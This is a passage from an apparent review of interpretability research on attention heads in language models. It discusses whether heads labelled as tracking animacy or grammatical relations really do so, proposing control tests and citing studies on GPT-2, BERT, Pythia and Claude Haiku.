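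The test with new answers and the original prompts is better controlled because it keeps the contrast between verbs. The full models score 100% because the researchers kept only pairs that the models got right. Faithfulness was 0.91 for Llama's circuit, 0.79 for Gemma's, 0.60 for Qwen's and 0.53 for GPT-2 Small's, so Llama's transferred well and the others lost part of the effect. The scoring adds some noise because only the first token of each name counted, so "New York" would count as "New".

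Punzo and colleagues then searched for circuits again, with the names as answers. The smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 were more accurate than the original circuits in every model except Llama, where accuracy was 81% instead of 89%. Many of their edges were also in the original circuits: 63% in Qwen, 69% in GPT-2 Small, 81% in Gemma and 94% in Llama. The models therefore seem to use many of the same connections whether the answer is "doctor" or a person's name. But both searches used the same verbs, so some of the shared edges may only carry information about the verb.

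## Whether "animacy" is the right description of what a head does

When Punzo and colleagues changed both the prompts and the possible answers, their animacy circuits mostly failed, although the full models still did well. A label such as "animacy head" may likewise be accurate only for the sentences used to identify the head. "Doctor" differs from "box" in more than animacy, since it names a human, is often the subject of a verb and suits verbs such as "examine". A head could respond to any of these differences. It could also have an unrelated function on kinds of text that nobody has tested.

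### Nouns that are only partly animate

Being alive, being sentient and being able to act on purpose usually go together. "Doctor" has all three properties and "box" has none, so comparing these two nouns cannot reveal which property a head responds to. Other nouns have some of the properties and lack the rest:

| Noun | Alive | Sentient | Acts on purpose | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
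| horse | yes | yes | yes | no |
| oak | yes | no | no | no |
| robot | no | no | in a sense | no |
| committee | only its members | only its members | yes | only its members |
| corpse | no | no | no | a human body |
| box | no | no | no | no |

"Horse" separates animacy from being human. A head that tracks animacy should respond to it as it does to "doctor", while a head that tracks humanness should respond as it does to "box". "Corpse" tests the same distinction in reverse, because it names a human body that is no longer alive. A head that responds to life should respond to "oak", and one that responds to purposeful action should respond to "robot" and "committee". Each category needs several nouns, because the contexts in which a single noun usually appears could affect the result. For example, texts about corpses also mention detectives, and texts about robots often describe them as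 having goals.

Most of the evidence does not distinguish animacy from humanness. In Punzo and colleagues' main test, all the animate answers named people, so "human" describes what their circuits favour at least as well as "animate" does. The researchers caution that the same computation may not handle animals or personified things.

### Where GPT-2 places animals and people

A model may not represent people and animals as equally animate. In *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, Vivian Li (2025) scored the animacy of nouns using their internal vectors in BERT and GPT-2. Li took up to 30 sentences for each noun from the Brown corpus and averaged the noun's vectors in each layer. Li then subtracted the average for about 50 object nouns from the average for about 50 animal nouns to get a direction, and scored each noun by how far its vector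 reached along that direction.

Animals scored highest, then humans, then objects. In BERT, all the differences were significant in every layer. In GPT-2, humans scored significantly above objects in every layer except the last, but animals scored significantly above humans in only four of the twelve layers. This order agrees with surveys of English speakers but not with grammatical hierarchies, which put humans above animals. In one survey, 1,500 people rated 1,200 nouns, and they rated animals, especially mammals and birds, above humans on being alive, reproducing and being likely to move.

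Li concludes that grammatical animacy must come partly from innate biases, since neither people's ratings nor the statistics of text produce the grammatical order. But how Li built the direction may explain part of this result. Suppose a vector has three numbers, one for being alive, one for topics that go with animals and one for topics that go with people. Animals are (1, 1, 0), humans (1, 0, 1) and objects (0, 0, 0). The direction from objects to animals gives animals a score of 1.41 and humans 0.71. Using the direction from objects to humans instead reverses the two scores, even though the vectors haven't changed.

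A researcher who scores what a head writes faces the same problem. If the direction used for scoring comes from pairs such as "doctor" and "box", it will mix animacy with humanness, and "horse" may score low even if the head writes the same animacy information for "horse" as for "doctor". In the example, a direction built from equal numbers of human and animal nouns gives both groups a score of 1.22.

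Some of Li's scores also reflect grammar. In GPT-2, subject forms of pronouns consistently scored higher than other forms. "I" and "me" refer to the same person, so a direction that separates them must partly track something other than animacy, probably whether the pronoun is a subject.

### Frequency, typical agents and suitable verbs

Frequency is the easiest of these properties to separate from animacy. A researcher can pair a common animate noun with a rarer inanimate one, such as "man" and "lever", and a rarer animate noun with a common inanimate one, such as "monk" and "house". If a head tracks animacy, its response should go in the same direction for both pairs, but if it tracks frequency, the direction should reverse. Punzo and colleagues say that stronger tests of their circuits would need better control of frequency and plausibility.

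To test whether a head tracks animacy or typical agents, researchers can use nouns like "storm" and "victim". A storm is inanimate but usually does something, while a victim is animate but usually has something done to them. A head that tracks typical agents should group "storm" with "doctor".

A head may respond to a noun's role in the sentence rather than its animacy. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, head 2.9 (layer 3, head 10 in the paper, which counts from one). At the verb, it gave an average of 0.52 of its attention to the subject. Its attention pattern was similar whether a sentence's two nouns were swapped or one was replaced, so it seems to follow the role rather than the noun.

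In ordinary text, a head like 2.9 would attend to many animate nouns because agents are often animate. Comparing the sentence openings "The man hit the truck and" and "The truck hit the man and" can show whether a head selects subjects or animate nouns. At "and", a head that selects subjects should attend to the first noun in both, whereas one that selects animate nouns should attend to "man" in both.

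The fit between noun and verb is a serious alternative in GPT-2, given that head 8.3 prefers nouns that suit the verb, as Merullo and colleagues found. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also reports that GPT-2 handles the plausibility of noun-verb combinations more like people do than the other models it tested. A good control comes from a set of 1,500 sentences that Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, used to test commercial and open models. One opening is "At the club the cocktails are served by the", with five possible endings:

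| Ending | Animate | Related to the scene | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| barmaid | yes | yes | yes |
| drunkard | yes | yes | no |
| queen | yes | no | no |
| tonic | no | yes | no |
| dirt | no | no | no |

A head that tracks animacy should respond similarly to "drunkard" and "queen", and differently to "tonic" and "dirt". A head that tracks relatedness to the scene should group "drunkard" with "tonic", and one that tracks plausibility should respond differently only to "barmaid". People and models were worse at rejecting implausible endings related to the scene, like "drunkard", than unrelated ones, like "queen", so relatedness affects behaviour even when animacy stays the same.

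A head that responds to the topic of the surrounding text can also appear to respond to animacy. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that attention layers write features for broad topics, such as pets. A head that wrote the pet feature would respond to both "dog" and "leash", so inanimate nouns from the same topics belong in the control set.

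### A positional signal that depended on "and"

Kissane and colleagues also showed how such controls can correct a description. In the indirect-object task, induction heads in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 Small pass on a signal that helps later heads avoid the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues proposed that this signal records only whether the name first appeared before or after the "and" in "John and Mary". An earlier team had called it a positional signal, which suggests that it records the name's place in the sentence or the distance between its two mentions.

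They took the outputs of both attention layers from altered prompts and patched them in at the second mention of the name. In one set of prompts, they replaced the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The patched outputs preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero gives 0%. In another set, they only changed "and" to "alongside", and the patched outputs preserved 43%.

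A researcher could test an animacy head in the same way, first changing frequency, role and topic while keeping animacy fixed, and then changing only animacy.

### Stories about a peanut in love

All these controls compare different nouns, which always differ in several ways. The strongest test keeps the same noun and changes whether the thing it names is animate. Hanna and colleagues ran this test on whole models in 2023, using stories in which objects behave like people, such as a peanut in love. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and three each of Meta's OPT and LLaMA models, all much weaker than the best models of 2026.

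The question was whether the models had learned more than word associations. They reached over 80% accuracy on simple BLiMP pairs, such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork", but a model could do this by learning that "book" rarely appears before "cleaned", without representing any particular book as inanimate.

The stories came from earlier experiments on people, which measured the N400, a brain response that increases when a word's meaning is unexpected. The first set had 60 stories, each with one version about a person and one about an object in the same role. In one story, a nurse comforts either a crying sailor or a crying oar. Participants' N400 was high when they first heard the object mentioned, but by the third mention it was no different from their response to the person. The models' surprisal also fell steeply, but at the third mention most models still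 had significantly higher surprisal for the object than for the person. Only the largest models showed no difference.

Repetition alone could explain much of the drop, because induction heads make a repeated word easier to predict whatever the story is about. Hanna and colleagues therefore used another 60 stories that end with an adjective. In one, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers and sing songs, and the ending calls him either "foolish" or "valuable". Average surprisal was much lower in every model for adjectives that suited the story, such as "foolish". Without the story, it was lower for adjectives like "valuable", so the story had overridden the usual associations of words like "diamond".

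A third set of 120 stories avoided repetition by using two different words that imply an animate subject, such as "smile" and then "amazed". When the subject was a peanut, surprisal fell slightly from the first word to the second. When it was a man, surprisal stayed the same or rose. The gap between man and peanut was smaller in stronger models but remained significant in all of them.

Even these results do not prove that the models represented the peanut as animate. A model could predict "foolish" from the erasers and the songs without using the diamond at all. Hanna and colleagues cite a simple model from another team that works roughly this way.

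### Very short contexts and their failures

To give the model less help from the story, Hanna and colleagues cut the context to a single verb, as in "The chair spoke and began to". They sampled 10,000 such openings from combinations of 181 inanimate nouns and 191 verbs that imply an animate subject. For each opening, they compared the model's next-word predictions with those after "The woman began to" (or another word for a person) and after "The chair began to".

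Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(A\,\|\,O)=\sum_w A(w)\,\log\frac{A(w)}{O(w)}
$$

Here *A*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* after the opening about a person, and *O*(*w*) is its probability after the opening about the speaking chair. Suppose the only possible words are "sing" and "creak". If the model gives "sing" a probability of 0.8 for the woman and 0.5 for the speaking chair, the divergence between them is about 0.19. If it gives "sing" only 0.1 for the ordinary chair, the divergence between the woman and that chair is about 1.36. In that case, "spoke" would have moved the predictions most of the way towards those for a person.

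In all ten models, adding the verb moved the predictions towards those for a person. In the OPT models, and to a lesser extent in LLaMA, the predictions for the speaking object ended up closer to those for a person than to those for the ordinary object.

The effect varied greatly from one opening to another. "The kilt commented and started to" continued most often with "walk", and "laugh" was also among the top five words. "The telephone sighed and began to" continued with "ring", and "The dime retired and was very" with "rare". These last two openings ranked 10,000th and 9,994th for similarity to a person. The dime may be an unfair example, since coins do go out of circulation, but "ring" is a poor continuation for a telephone that sighs. Verbs for mental acts, such as "think", had a stronger effect than verbs for physical ones, such as "walk". Human ratings of how animate or concrete each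 noun was did not explain the differences between them.

A single verb can still be a shallow clue, because "spoke" may make "sing" more likely no matter who spoke. "The chair she spoke about began to" would be a useful comparison, because it contains the same verb but the chair remains inanimate.

Ranaldi and colleagues repeated the longer stories with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The results were broadly the same, with high surprise at first and little difference between people and objects later. However, they measured surprise by asking each model to rate its own from 0 to 30, and these ratings may be only weakly related to the probabilities the model assigns.

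### The peanut test for a single head

No study appears to have applied the peanut test to single heads. Hanna and colleagues studied only models' behaviour, and Punzo and colleagues looked inside models but did not test personified agents.

The stories with adjectives would be a good place to start with GPT-2 Small, because even this model favoured adjectives like "foolish". Shorter texts would make patching easier. These two contain the same words:

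- The girl watched the oar and cried. The oar was very
- The oar watched the girl and cried. The oar was very

The oar is an ordinary object in the first text and a character in the second. "Cried" appears in both, so its mere presence cannot explain a difference in a head's response to the last "oar". But the swap also makes the first "oar" a subject. To correct for this, the researcher can run the same two texts with "sailor", who is animate in both, and calculate

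$$
(r_{\text{oar acts}}-r_{\text{oar inert}})-(r_{\text{sailor acts}}-r_{\text{sailor inert}})
$$

where *r* is the strength of the head's response, for example how far its output points in the animate direction. If the responses are 0.9 and 0.3 for the oar, and 1.1 and 1.0 for the sailor, the result is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. The story has then changed the head's response to "oar" well beyond the effect of being a subject.

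A result near zero would mean that the head responds to the noun's usual meaning. Some heads can respond only to that. A first-layer head computes its value for the last "oar" from just the word and its position, so the value is the same in both texts. Head 1.5 also depends almost entirely on the word itself. Such a head may still distinguish animate nouns from inanimate ones in general, but its output cannot reflect that a particular oar is crying.

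The researcher should first check that the model itself passes the test. If GPT-2 Small assigns "sad" no higher probability after the second text than after the first, a head's failure may only reflect the model's limits.

### One head with three jobs

Even a head that passes every control may do something unrelated on other text. Luger and colleagues found an example in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified this head as measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things on ordinary text. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

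Attention patterns alone might have exaggerated the difference between the head's three behaviours, because a head can process different words in similar ways. Luger and colleagues therefore reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to the few directions in which they varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters each time, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs.

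Their description of one job was still incomplete. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had found no sign of this limit in the attention patterns or in their analysis of individual examples.

A head can write in many directions, so it can do several jobs and later layers can still separate the results. For example, they could read information about years from one direction and information about line width from another. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its uses. A head could therefore write a clean animacy signal after nouns and something quite different after numbers, and prompts containing only nouns would not reveal the second job.

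### Many uses that may be one job

The opposite risk is that one general job may look like several, as with another head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work found that this head selects the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. But none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions, and the head was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue between two speakers.

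This time, the queries, keys and outputs formed a single cloud with no clusters. In every example Luger and colleagues examined, the head attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Features for different kinds of relevant content were almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years.

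Luger and colleagues think this head probably does one job, but they are not fully convinced. They had studied only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on new text. The same uncertainty could apply to an animacy head. If a head responded to animate nouns, proper names and the speakers in a dialogue, it might have three jobs, or the single job of tracking who could act next.

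A third head attends to the city that does not belong to the country, and it succeeded on 98% of 185 test sentences. Those sentences all followed the same template, so the score showed only that the description worked for that template. In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. In others, it attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does with places and had not fully explained that part.

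### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues inspected every head in GPT-2 Small to find out how common such heads are. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer, a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's output from a few features at a time, chosen from a large set. Each feature is a direction, and many correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

The autoencoders worked on the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, placed end to end before the output matrix combines them. Each feature therefore has 12 parts, one for each head, and the length of a part indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is

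$$
h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}
$$

where *d*<sub>i,k</sub> is the part of the feature for head *k*. If one part is six times as long as each of the other 11, its head has a share of 6/17, or about 35%.

For each head, the researchers took the ten features in which it had the largest share and looked at the texts that activated them. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130 heads are about 90% of the total, so the researchers estimated that at least 90% of the heads do several jobs.

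The features of one of these heads, 10.2, suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They checked this without the autoencoders by writing test prompts for both tasks and removing each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The 90% figure is less certain than the result for head 10.2. An autoencoder may split a single job into several features, which a person may then judge to be unrelated. This method would probably count the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as polysemantic, because completely different features are active for multiple-choice questions and sentiment. But the method may also miss jobs that a head does outside its top ten features.

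Unclear features may also have inflated the estimate. In random samples from all layers, about 80% of features were interpretable. If the same rate applied independently to each of a head's top ten features, only about 11% of heads would have ten interpretable features (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107). That is close to the 10% of heads that Kissane and colleagues considered candidates for a single job. The features are probably not fully independent, but requiring all ten to match would exclude many heads even if each had only one job.

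Related heads may also behave differently despite sharing a label. Of the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, head 5.5 continues a sequence after a single repeated token, while head 5.1 mostly needs two or more. Kissane and colleagues took real text with longer repeats and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that would continue the sequence fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

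### What the label "animacy head" may claim

Suppose that a head in GPT-2 Small writes different vectors at "that" after "doctor" and "box", that the difference holds for new nouns and sentence frames, and that patching it changes the model's choice between active and passive. A researcher can then say that the head carries information about the modified noun that affects this choice. That information can be called animacy only if the head responds to "horse" as it does to "doctor", and if frequency, typical roles and topic do not explain the result. To claim that the head tracks whether a particular thing is animate, the researcher also needs a positive result from the peanut test.

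None of this shows that tracking animacy is the head's main function. The relative clauses that Li, Cong and Francis studied are rare in web text. Luger and colleagues think a model is unlikely to use a whole head just for multiple-choice questions, because they make up a small part of its training text, and the same reasoning applies to relative clauses like these. A head that helps with them probably does something more general, or has other functions as well.

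Kissane and colleagues demonstrated a suitable check on a feature from a small two-layer model. They thought the feature marked places where "board" should come next because it had followed the current word earlier in the text. They wrote a simple program to find such places and compared them with where the feature was active. Strong activity almost always matched the program's results, but weak activity sometimes did not. In a million tokens, the program found 68 places where the feature was inactive, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in all of them.

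A researcher would start from a rule such as "attends from 'that' to an animate modified noun" and test it on randomly chosen text. They would measure what share of the head's strong attention fits the rule, and how often the head attends as predicted where the rule applies. If the head attended as predicted in 90% of the relevant clauses, but only 3% of its strong attention fit the rule, the head would be important for those clauses, but "animacy head" would poorly describe what it usually does.

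## What findings about single heads show about learned grammar and meaning

Animacy belongs partly to grammar and partly to meaning. In Russian it determines the form of a direct object, while in English "the box thinks" is odd mainly because boxes can't think. If a language model handled grammar and meaning in separate components, an animacy head could be part of either. Studies of other heads suggest that any such separation is partial. Some heads closely track grammatical relations, but this does not prove that the model uses those relations, and heads chosen because they track grammar can also matter a great deal for other tasks.

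### Heads that follow grammatical relations

The classic evidence for grammatical heads comes from BERT, whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads of BERT-base on *Wall Street Journal* sentences annotated with grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of the grammatically related word. In "The girl kicked the ball", a head that links direct objects to their verbs should attend from "ball" to "kicked" more than to any other word.

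Distance alone can produce a good score, as with the previous-token head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, so Clark and colleagues compared each head with the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance:

| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | "the" → "ball" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | "ball" → "kicked" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
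| Passive auxiliary to its verb | "was" → "kicked" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition to its object | "in" → "garden" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | "girl" → "kicked" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "stone" → "wall" | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The best head for direct objects scored 47 percentage points higher than its rule. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the scores a little, but not enough to explain that gap. In the last row the gap is only 0.2 points, so that head may just attend to the next word.

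No single head did well across all grammatical relations: the best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for always picking the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier to combine the attention of all the heads, with weights that depended on the words involved, and it was right 77% of the time. BERT's information about sentence structure is therefore spread over many heads, each with a narrow speciality.

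One head in the same model specialises in a task closer to meaning, linking different mentions of the same person or thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a set of hand-written rules and 52% for picking the nearest mention with the same main word. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms.

All these scores describe where heads attend. Clark and colleagues did not remove the heads to find out whether BERT's predictions depended on them.

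### Finding the subject without using it

Head 2.9 of GPT-2 Small, which gives the subject an average of 0.52 of its attention at the verb, shows why that test matters. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* also reports whether the model's predictions reflect who did what, based on 120 pairs like this one:

- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served
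- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer served

The two sentences contain the same words, but waitresses usually serve customers, so "served" should be less expected in the second. On these pairs, head 2.9 gave an average of 0.53 of its attention to the subject in both versions and only 0.18 or 0.19 to the object. Yet GPT-2 Small's surprisal at the verb did not clearly differ between the versions.

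The model does use nouns to predict verbs. When the researchers replaced a noun, so that an author had hired "readers" instead of an "illustrator", surprisal at "hired" rose considerably more than when they swapped the nouns. They conclude that the model probably identifies the roles correctly but barely uses them to judge whether the verb fits. They also trained classifiers on the vectors at the verb to separate plausible from implausible sentences. For GPT-2 Small, these classifiers did little better than chance on the swapped sentences in any layer.

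Another possible explanation is that head 2.9 attends to the nearest earlier noun, which is the subject in both example sentences. The researchers chose this head because it attended most to the subject in these same sentences, and they did not compare it with a fixed-distance rule, a check that Clark and colleagues did make for BERT. "The waitress near the customers served" would be a better test, because the noun nearest the verb is not the subject. If head 2.9 attended to "customers", it would not be finding subjects.

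The failure may also be specific to small models, since all the larger models in the study did better on the swapped sentences. Classifiers reached about 70% accuracy with GPT-2 Medium and BERT-large, and 80–90% with RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT. Unlike GPT-2 Medium, though, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large can also use the words after the verb.

Animacy can make a model appear better at distinguishing roles than it is. In another set of sentences, only the form of the verb differed, as in "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hearty meal was devouring". Every model, including GPT-2 Small, gave the second kind of verb a much lower probability. The researchers suggest that models may treat "devoured" and "devouring" as separate words. In this example, a model could also use the fact that meals are inanimate and cannot devour anything. Animacy does not help with "waitress" and "customer",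 since both are people.

Comparing "The hungry boy was devoured" with "The hungry boy was devouring" would show how much the animacy of the thing eaten contributes. Earlier work by Kauf and colleagues (2023), which the study cites, provides similar evidence. The models they tested could distinguish sentences with swapped nouns, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", only when one noun was animate and the other inanimate.

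### Animacy inside a grammatical category

A model could represent subjects and objects in purely structural terms, or its representation could include typical features of subjects, such as being animate. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) investigated this in multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages. For each of 24 languages, they trained a small classifier to tell apart the vectors of 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects of transitive verbs (verbs with an object).

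The classifiers were over 90% accurate for most languages in the best layers. A classifier trained on one language and tested on another was right 83% of the time on average in layer 10, which suggests that the model represents subjects in similar ways across languages.

Even with grammatical role held constant, being animate was associated with a 16% increase in the probability that a classifier would label a noun as a transitive subject, or agent. The classifiers also did not clearly classify passive subjects, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", where the lawyer is the grammatical subject but the cat does the chasing. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model represents being a subject as a matter of degree, which depends on meaning as well as syntax.

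The result shows that animacy is available in the same vectors as grammatical role, but it may be the classifier that mixes the two. Suppose that 70% of the transitive subjects in its training data are animate, compared with 30% of the objects. If a noun's vector otherwise leaves the two roles equally likely, a sensible classifier should give an animate noun a 70% chance of being a subject and an inanimate noun a 30% chance. If the grammatical evidence alone makes "subject" 99% likely, animacy should matter much less, with a 99.6% chance for an animate noun and 97.7% for an inanimate one. A classifier would behave this way even if the model stored role and animacy separately, as long as the role was sometimes unclear from the vector.

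Passive subjects raise a similar difficulty. The training examples included no passives, so a classifier could separate them by identifying either subjects or agents. Its uncertainty about the lawyer may reflect this ambiguity in the examples rather than uncertainty in BERT.

Papadimitriou and colleagues' evidence is only about what the vectors contain, because they did not study heads or alter the model. Li and colleagues' results on active and passive clauses show that animacy can affect a grammatical choice in a model's output. To connect the two findings, a researcher could remove the animacy information from a noun's vector and check whether the model still treats the noun as a subject, for instance when predicting the verb's ending.

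### Three heads for many constructions

Some grammatical patterns seem to depend on a few heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studies filler-gap dependencies, in which a word or phrase near the start of a clause fills an empty place later. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", "liked" still needs an object, such as "her".

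They compared seven constructions of this kind, including questions and relative clauses, by patching activations between sentences with and without a filler. They scored each component by the logarithm of the factor by which the patch reduced the odds of the right continuation. For example, if the odds of a full stop over "her" fell from 20:1 to 2:1, the score would be the logarithm of 10.

In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, which carry information from the filler to the verb, stood out in all these constructions. A control task about capital cities, with a similar distance between the relevant words, gave a different pattern. The results also held for new vocabulary and for a small set of naturally occurring sentences. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, also used a shared mechanism across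 the constructions, but in earlier layers.

Kumon and Yanaka found no such shared mechanism for negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. For example, "No actor sold any tickets" is fine, but "The actor sold any tickets" is not. Questions, conditionals and superlatives also allow these words. The important heads and MLPs varied among the eight contexts studied. Kumon and Yanaka suggest this is because the model has to combine sentence structure with the meaning of words like "no" and "if", which differs from one context to the next.

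This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on only one phenomenon of each kind, so the contrast could have other causes. It would be more convincing if other patterns that depend on meaning, including the effects of animacy, also lacked a shared mechanism.

Kumon and Yanaka then tested whether the three heads affect the model's judgement of whole sentences. They multiplied the heads' activations by 1.5 and ran Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same, so the heads contribute to this part of the model's grammar. But accuracy also improved on other patterns, including negative polarity items and agreement between a verb and a distant subject. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the heads may track sentence structure more generally. These gains also show that a head can help with a pattern even if the pattern has no shared mechanism.

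Saved copies of the model from different stages of training show how this sharing develops. Embedded questions, like the one about the teacher, are about 15 times as common in one English corpus as pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is you". By training step 4,000 of 143,000, patching scores in the residual stream for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level. At step 10,000, scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level, yet the model ended up using the same mechanism for both constructions. A head that helps with a rare construction may therefore have developed mostly through training on more common ones. The same could be true of heads that pass on animacy in relative clauses.

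Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) asked a broader question in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* They compared circuits in five models for ten tasks, some formal, such as producing grammatical text, and others functional, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the researchers found no single grammar network. Formal and functional tasks did separate when the researchers tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task.

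Functional tasks involve much more than word meaning, so this separation does not settle where animacy belongs. The animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues found, which are spread over most of the models' MLPs, would be a natural addition to such a comparison.

### Disrupting the grammatical heads

If a model had heads dedicated to grammar, disrupting them should mainly damage its grammar. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 XL and two newer models in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (2026). In "He sat on the chair", the standard annotation links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". The researchers ranked the heads by how often each linked pairs like "sat" and "chair", and separately by how often each linked pairs like "sat" and "on", which the annotation connects only through "chair".

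They took the top 10% of heads from each ranking (120 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL) and flattened their attention. Each head kept its usual weight on the start token and divided the rest equally among the other available positions. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-2 XL lost on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a broad passage of text.

| Heads with flattened attention | Loss on BLiMP | Loss on LAMBADA |
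|---|---|---|
| Linking "sat" and "chair" | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Linking "sat" and "on" | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were greater than the losses from flattening random sets of the same number of heads. The model therefore depends on where these heads attend, which Clark and colleagues' accuracy figures could not establish. But the same heads matter at least as much for LAMBADA, which is not a test of grammar. The two columns are not directly comparable, because guessing scores 50% on BLiMP and close to zero on LAMBADA. Even so, a loss of 33 points shows that the model also needs heads chosen for grammatical relations to understand a passage.

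Distance may explain part of the difference between the first two rows. About 48% of the pairs like "sat" and "on" are neighbouring words, compared with 2% of the pairs like "sat" and "chair". The second ranking therefore favours heads that attend to the previous word, and disrupting those could harm many abilities.

Sashida and colleagues recalculated the rankings without neighbouring words. The best GPT-2 XL head for pairs like "sat" and "on" then found 57% of them instead of 71%, so it did not rely only on adjacency. But they seem to have chosen which heads to flatten from the original rankings. Repeating the intervention with the recalculated rankings would show whether links between distant words matter as much.

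One loose grammatical relation links clauses placed side by side, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing". Flattening the heads that best matched this relation did no more damage than flattening random heads. A head can therefore match an annotated relation better than other heads without being more important than them.

### What close reading contributes

Sashida and colleagues got the idea of linking "sat" directly to "on" from examples in which some heads attended from a preposition straight to the verb. They then tested the idea on nine pairs of relations and paths. Qualitative studies of heads are valuable because they suggest hypotheses that a researcher would not have found in an existing list of grammatical relations.

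Findings about single heads can also show that a head links words differently from the way linguists do. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that links the thing owned to the "'s" in possessives, whereas the annotation links it to the owner. Automatic scoring would therefore have marked the head wrong. After examining what the head did, they counted "'s" as correct. This change is sensible, but the revised description still needs testing on new sentences.

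*Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) is a small, productive study that leaves alternative explanations open. Arnold and Gröbner wrote 100 prompts for the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. One prompt introduces a carpenter with a saw and a beam with a notch, then continues "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The model can complete this with "saw", an instrument that goes with the verb, or "notch", an attribute that goes with the noun. It chose instruments in 75% of cases, attributes in 4% and other words in 21%.

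Using direct logit attribution, they found that head 0.2 pushed most strongly towards instruments. By multiplying the head's value vectors by negative numbers, they could lower the share of instruments to 33% and raise the share of attributes to 36%. Scaling other heads had much weaker effects. The intervention shows that changing one head can shift the grammatical role of the model's next word.

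Reversing the head's contribution with a negative multiplier does not show that the head normally causes the preference for instruments. Reversing the contribution is a stronger change than removing it, and Arnold and Gröbner do not report the effect of a multiplier of zero, which would remove it. The instrument also comes before the attribute in all the example prompts they give, so a head that favoured the first object mentioned would produce the same result. Swapping the opening sentences, so that the beam's notch comes before the carpenter's saw, would distinguish between the two explanations.

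Critics of qualitative studies can reasonably object that a few examples prove little. A head that fits its description in 20 out of 20 randomly chosen cases could still fail in 14% of all cases, because a head with that failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. If the head fits in 100 out of 100 cases, the corresponding failure rate is 3%. These figures apply only to random samples, but researchers often pick the clearest examples.

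The number of examples needed depends on the claim. One well-controlled intervention can show that a head sometimes affects a prediction, but a claim about what the head usually does requires a large random sample. Kumon and Yanaka's tests on new vocabulary and natural sentences are a good guide for testing what a head usually does.

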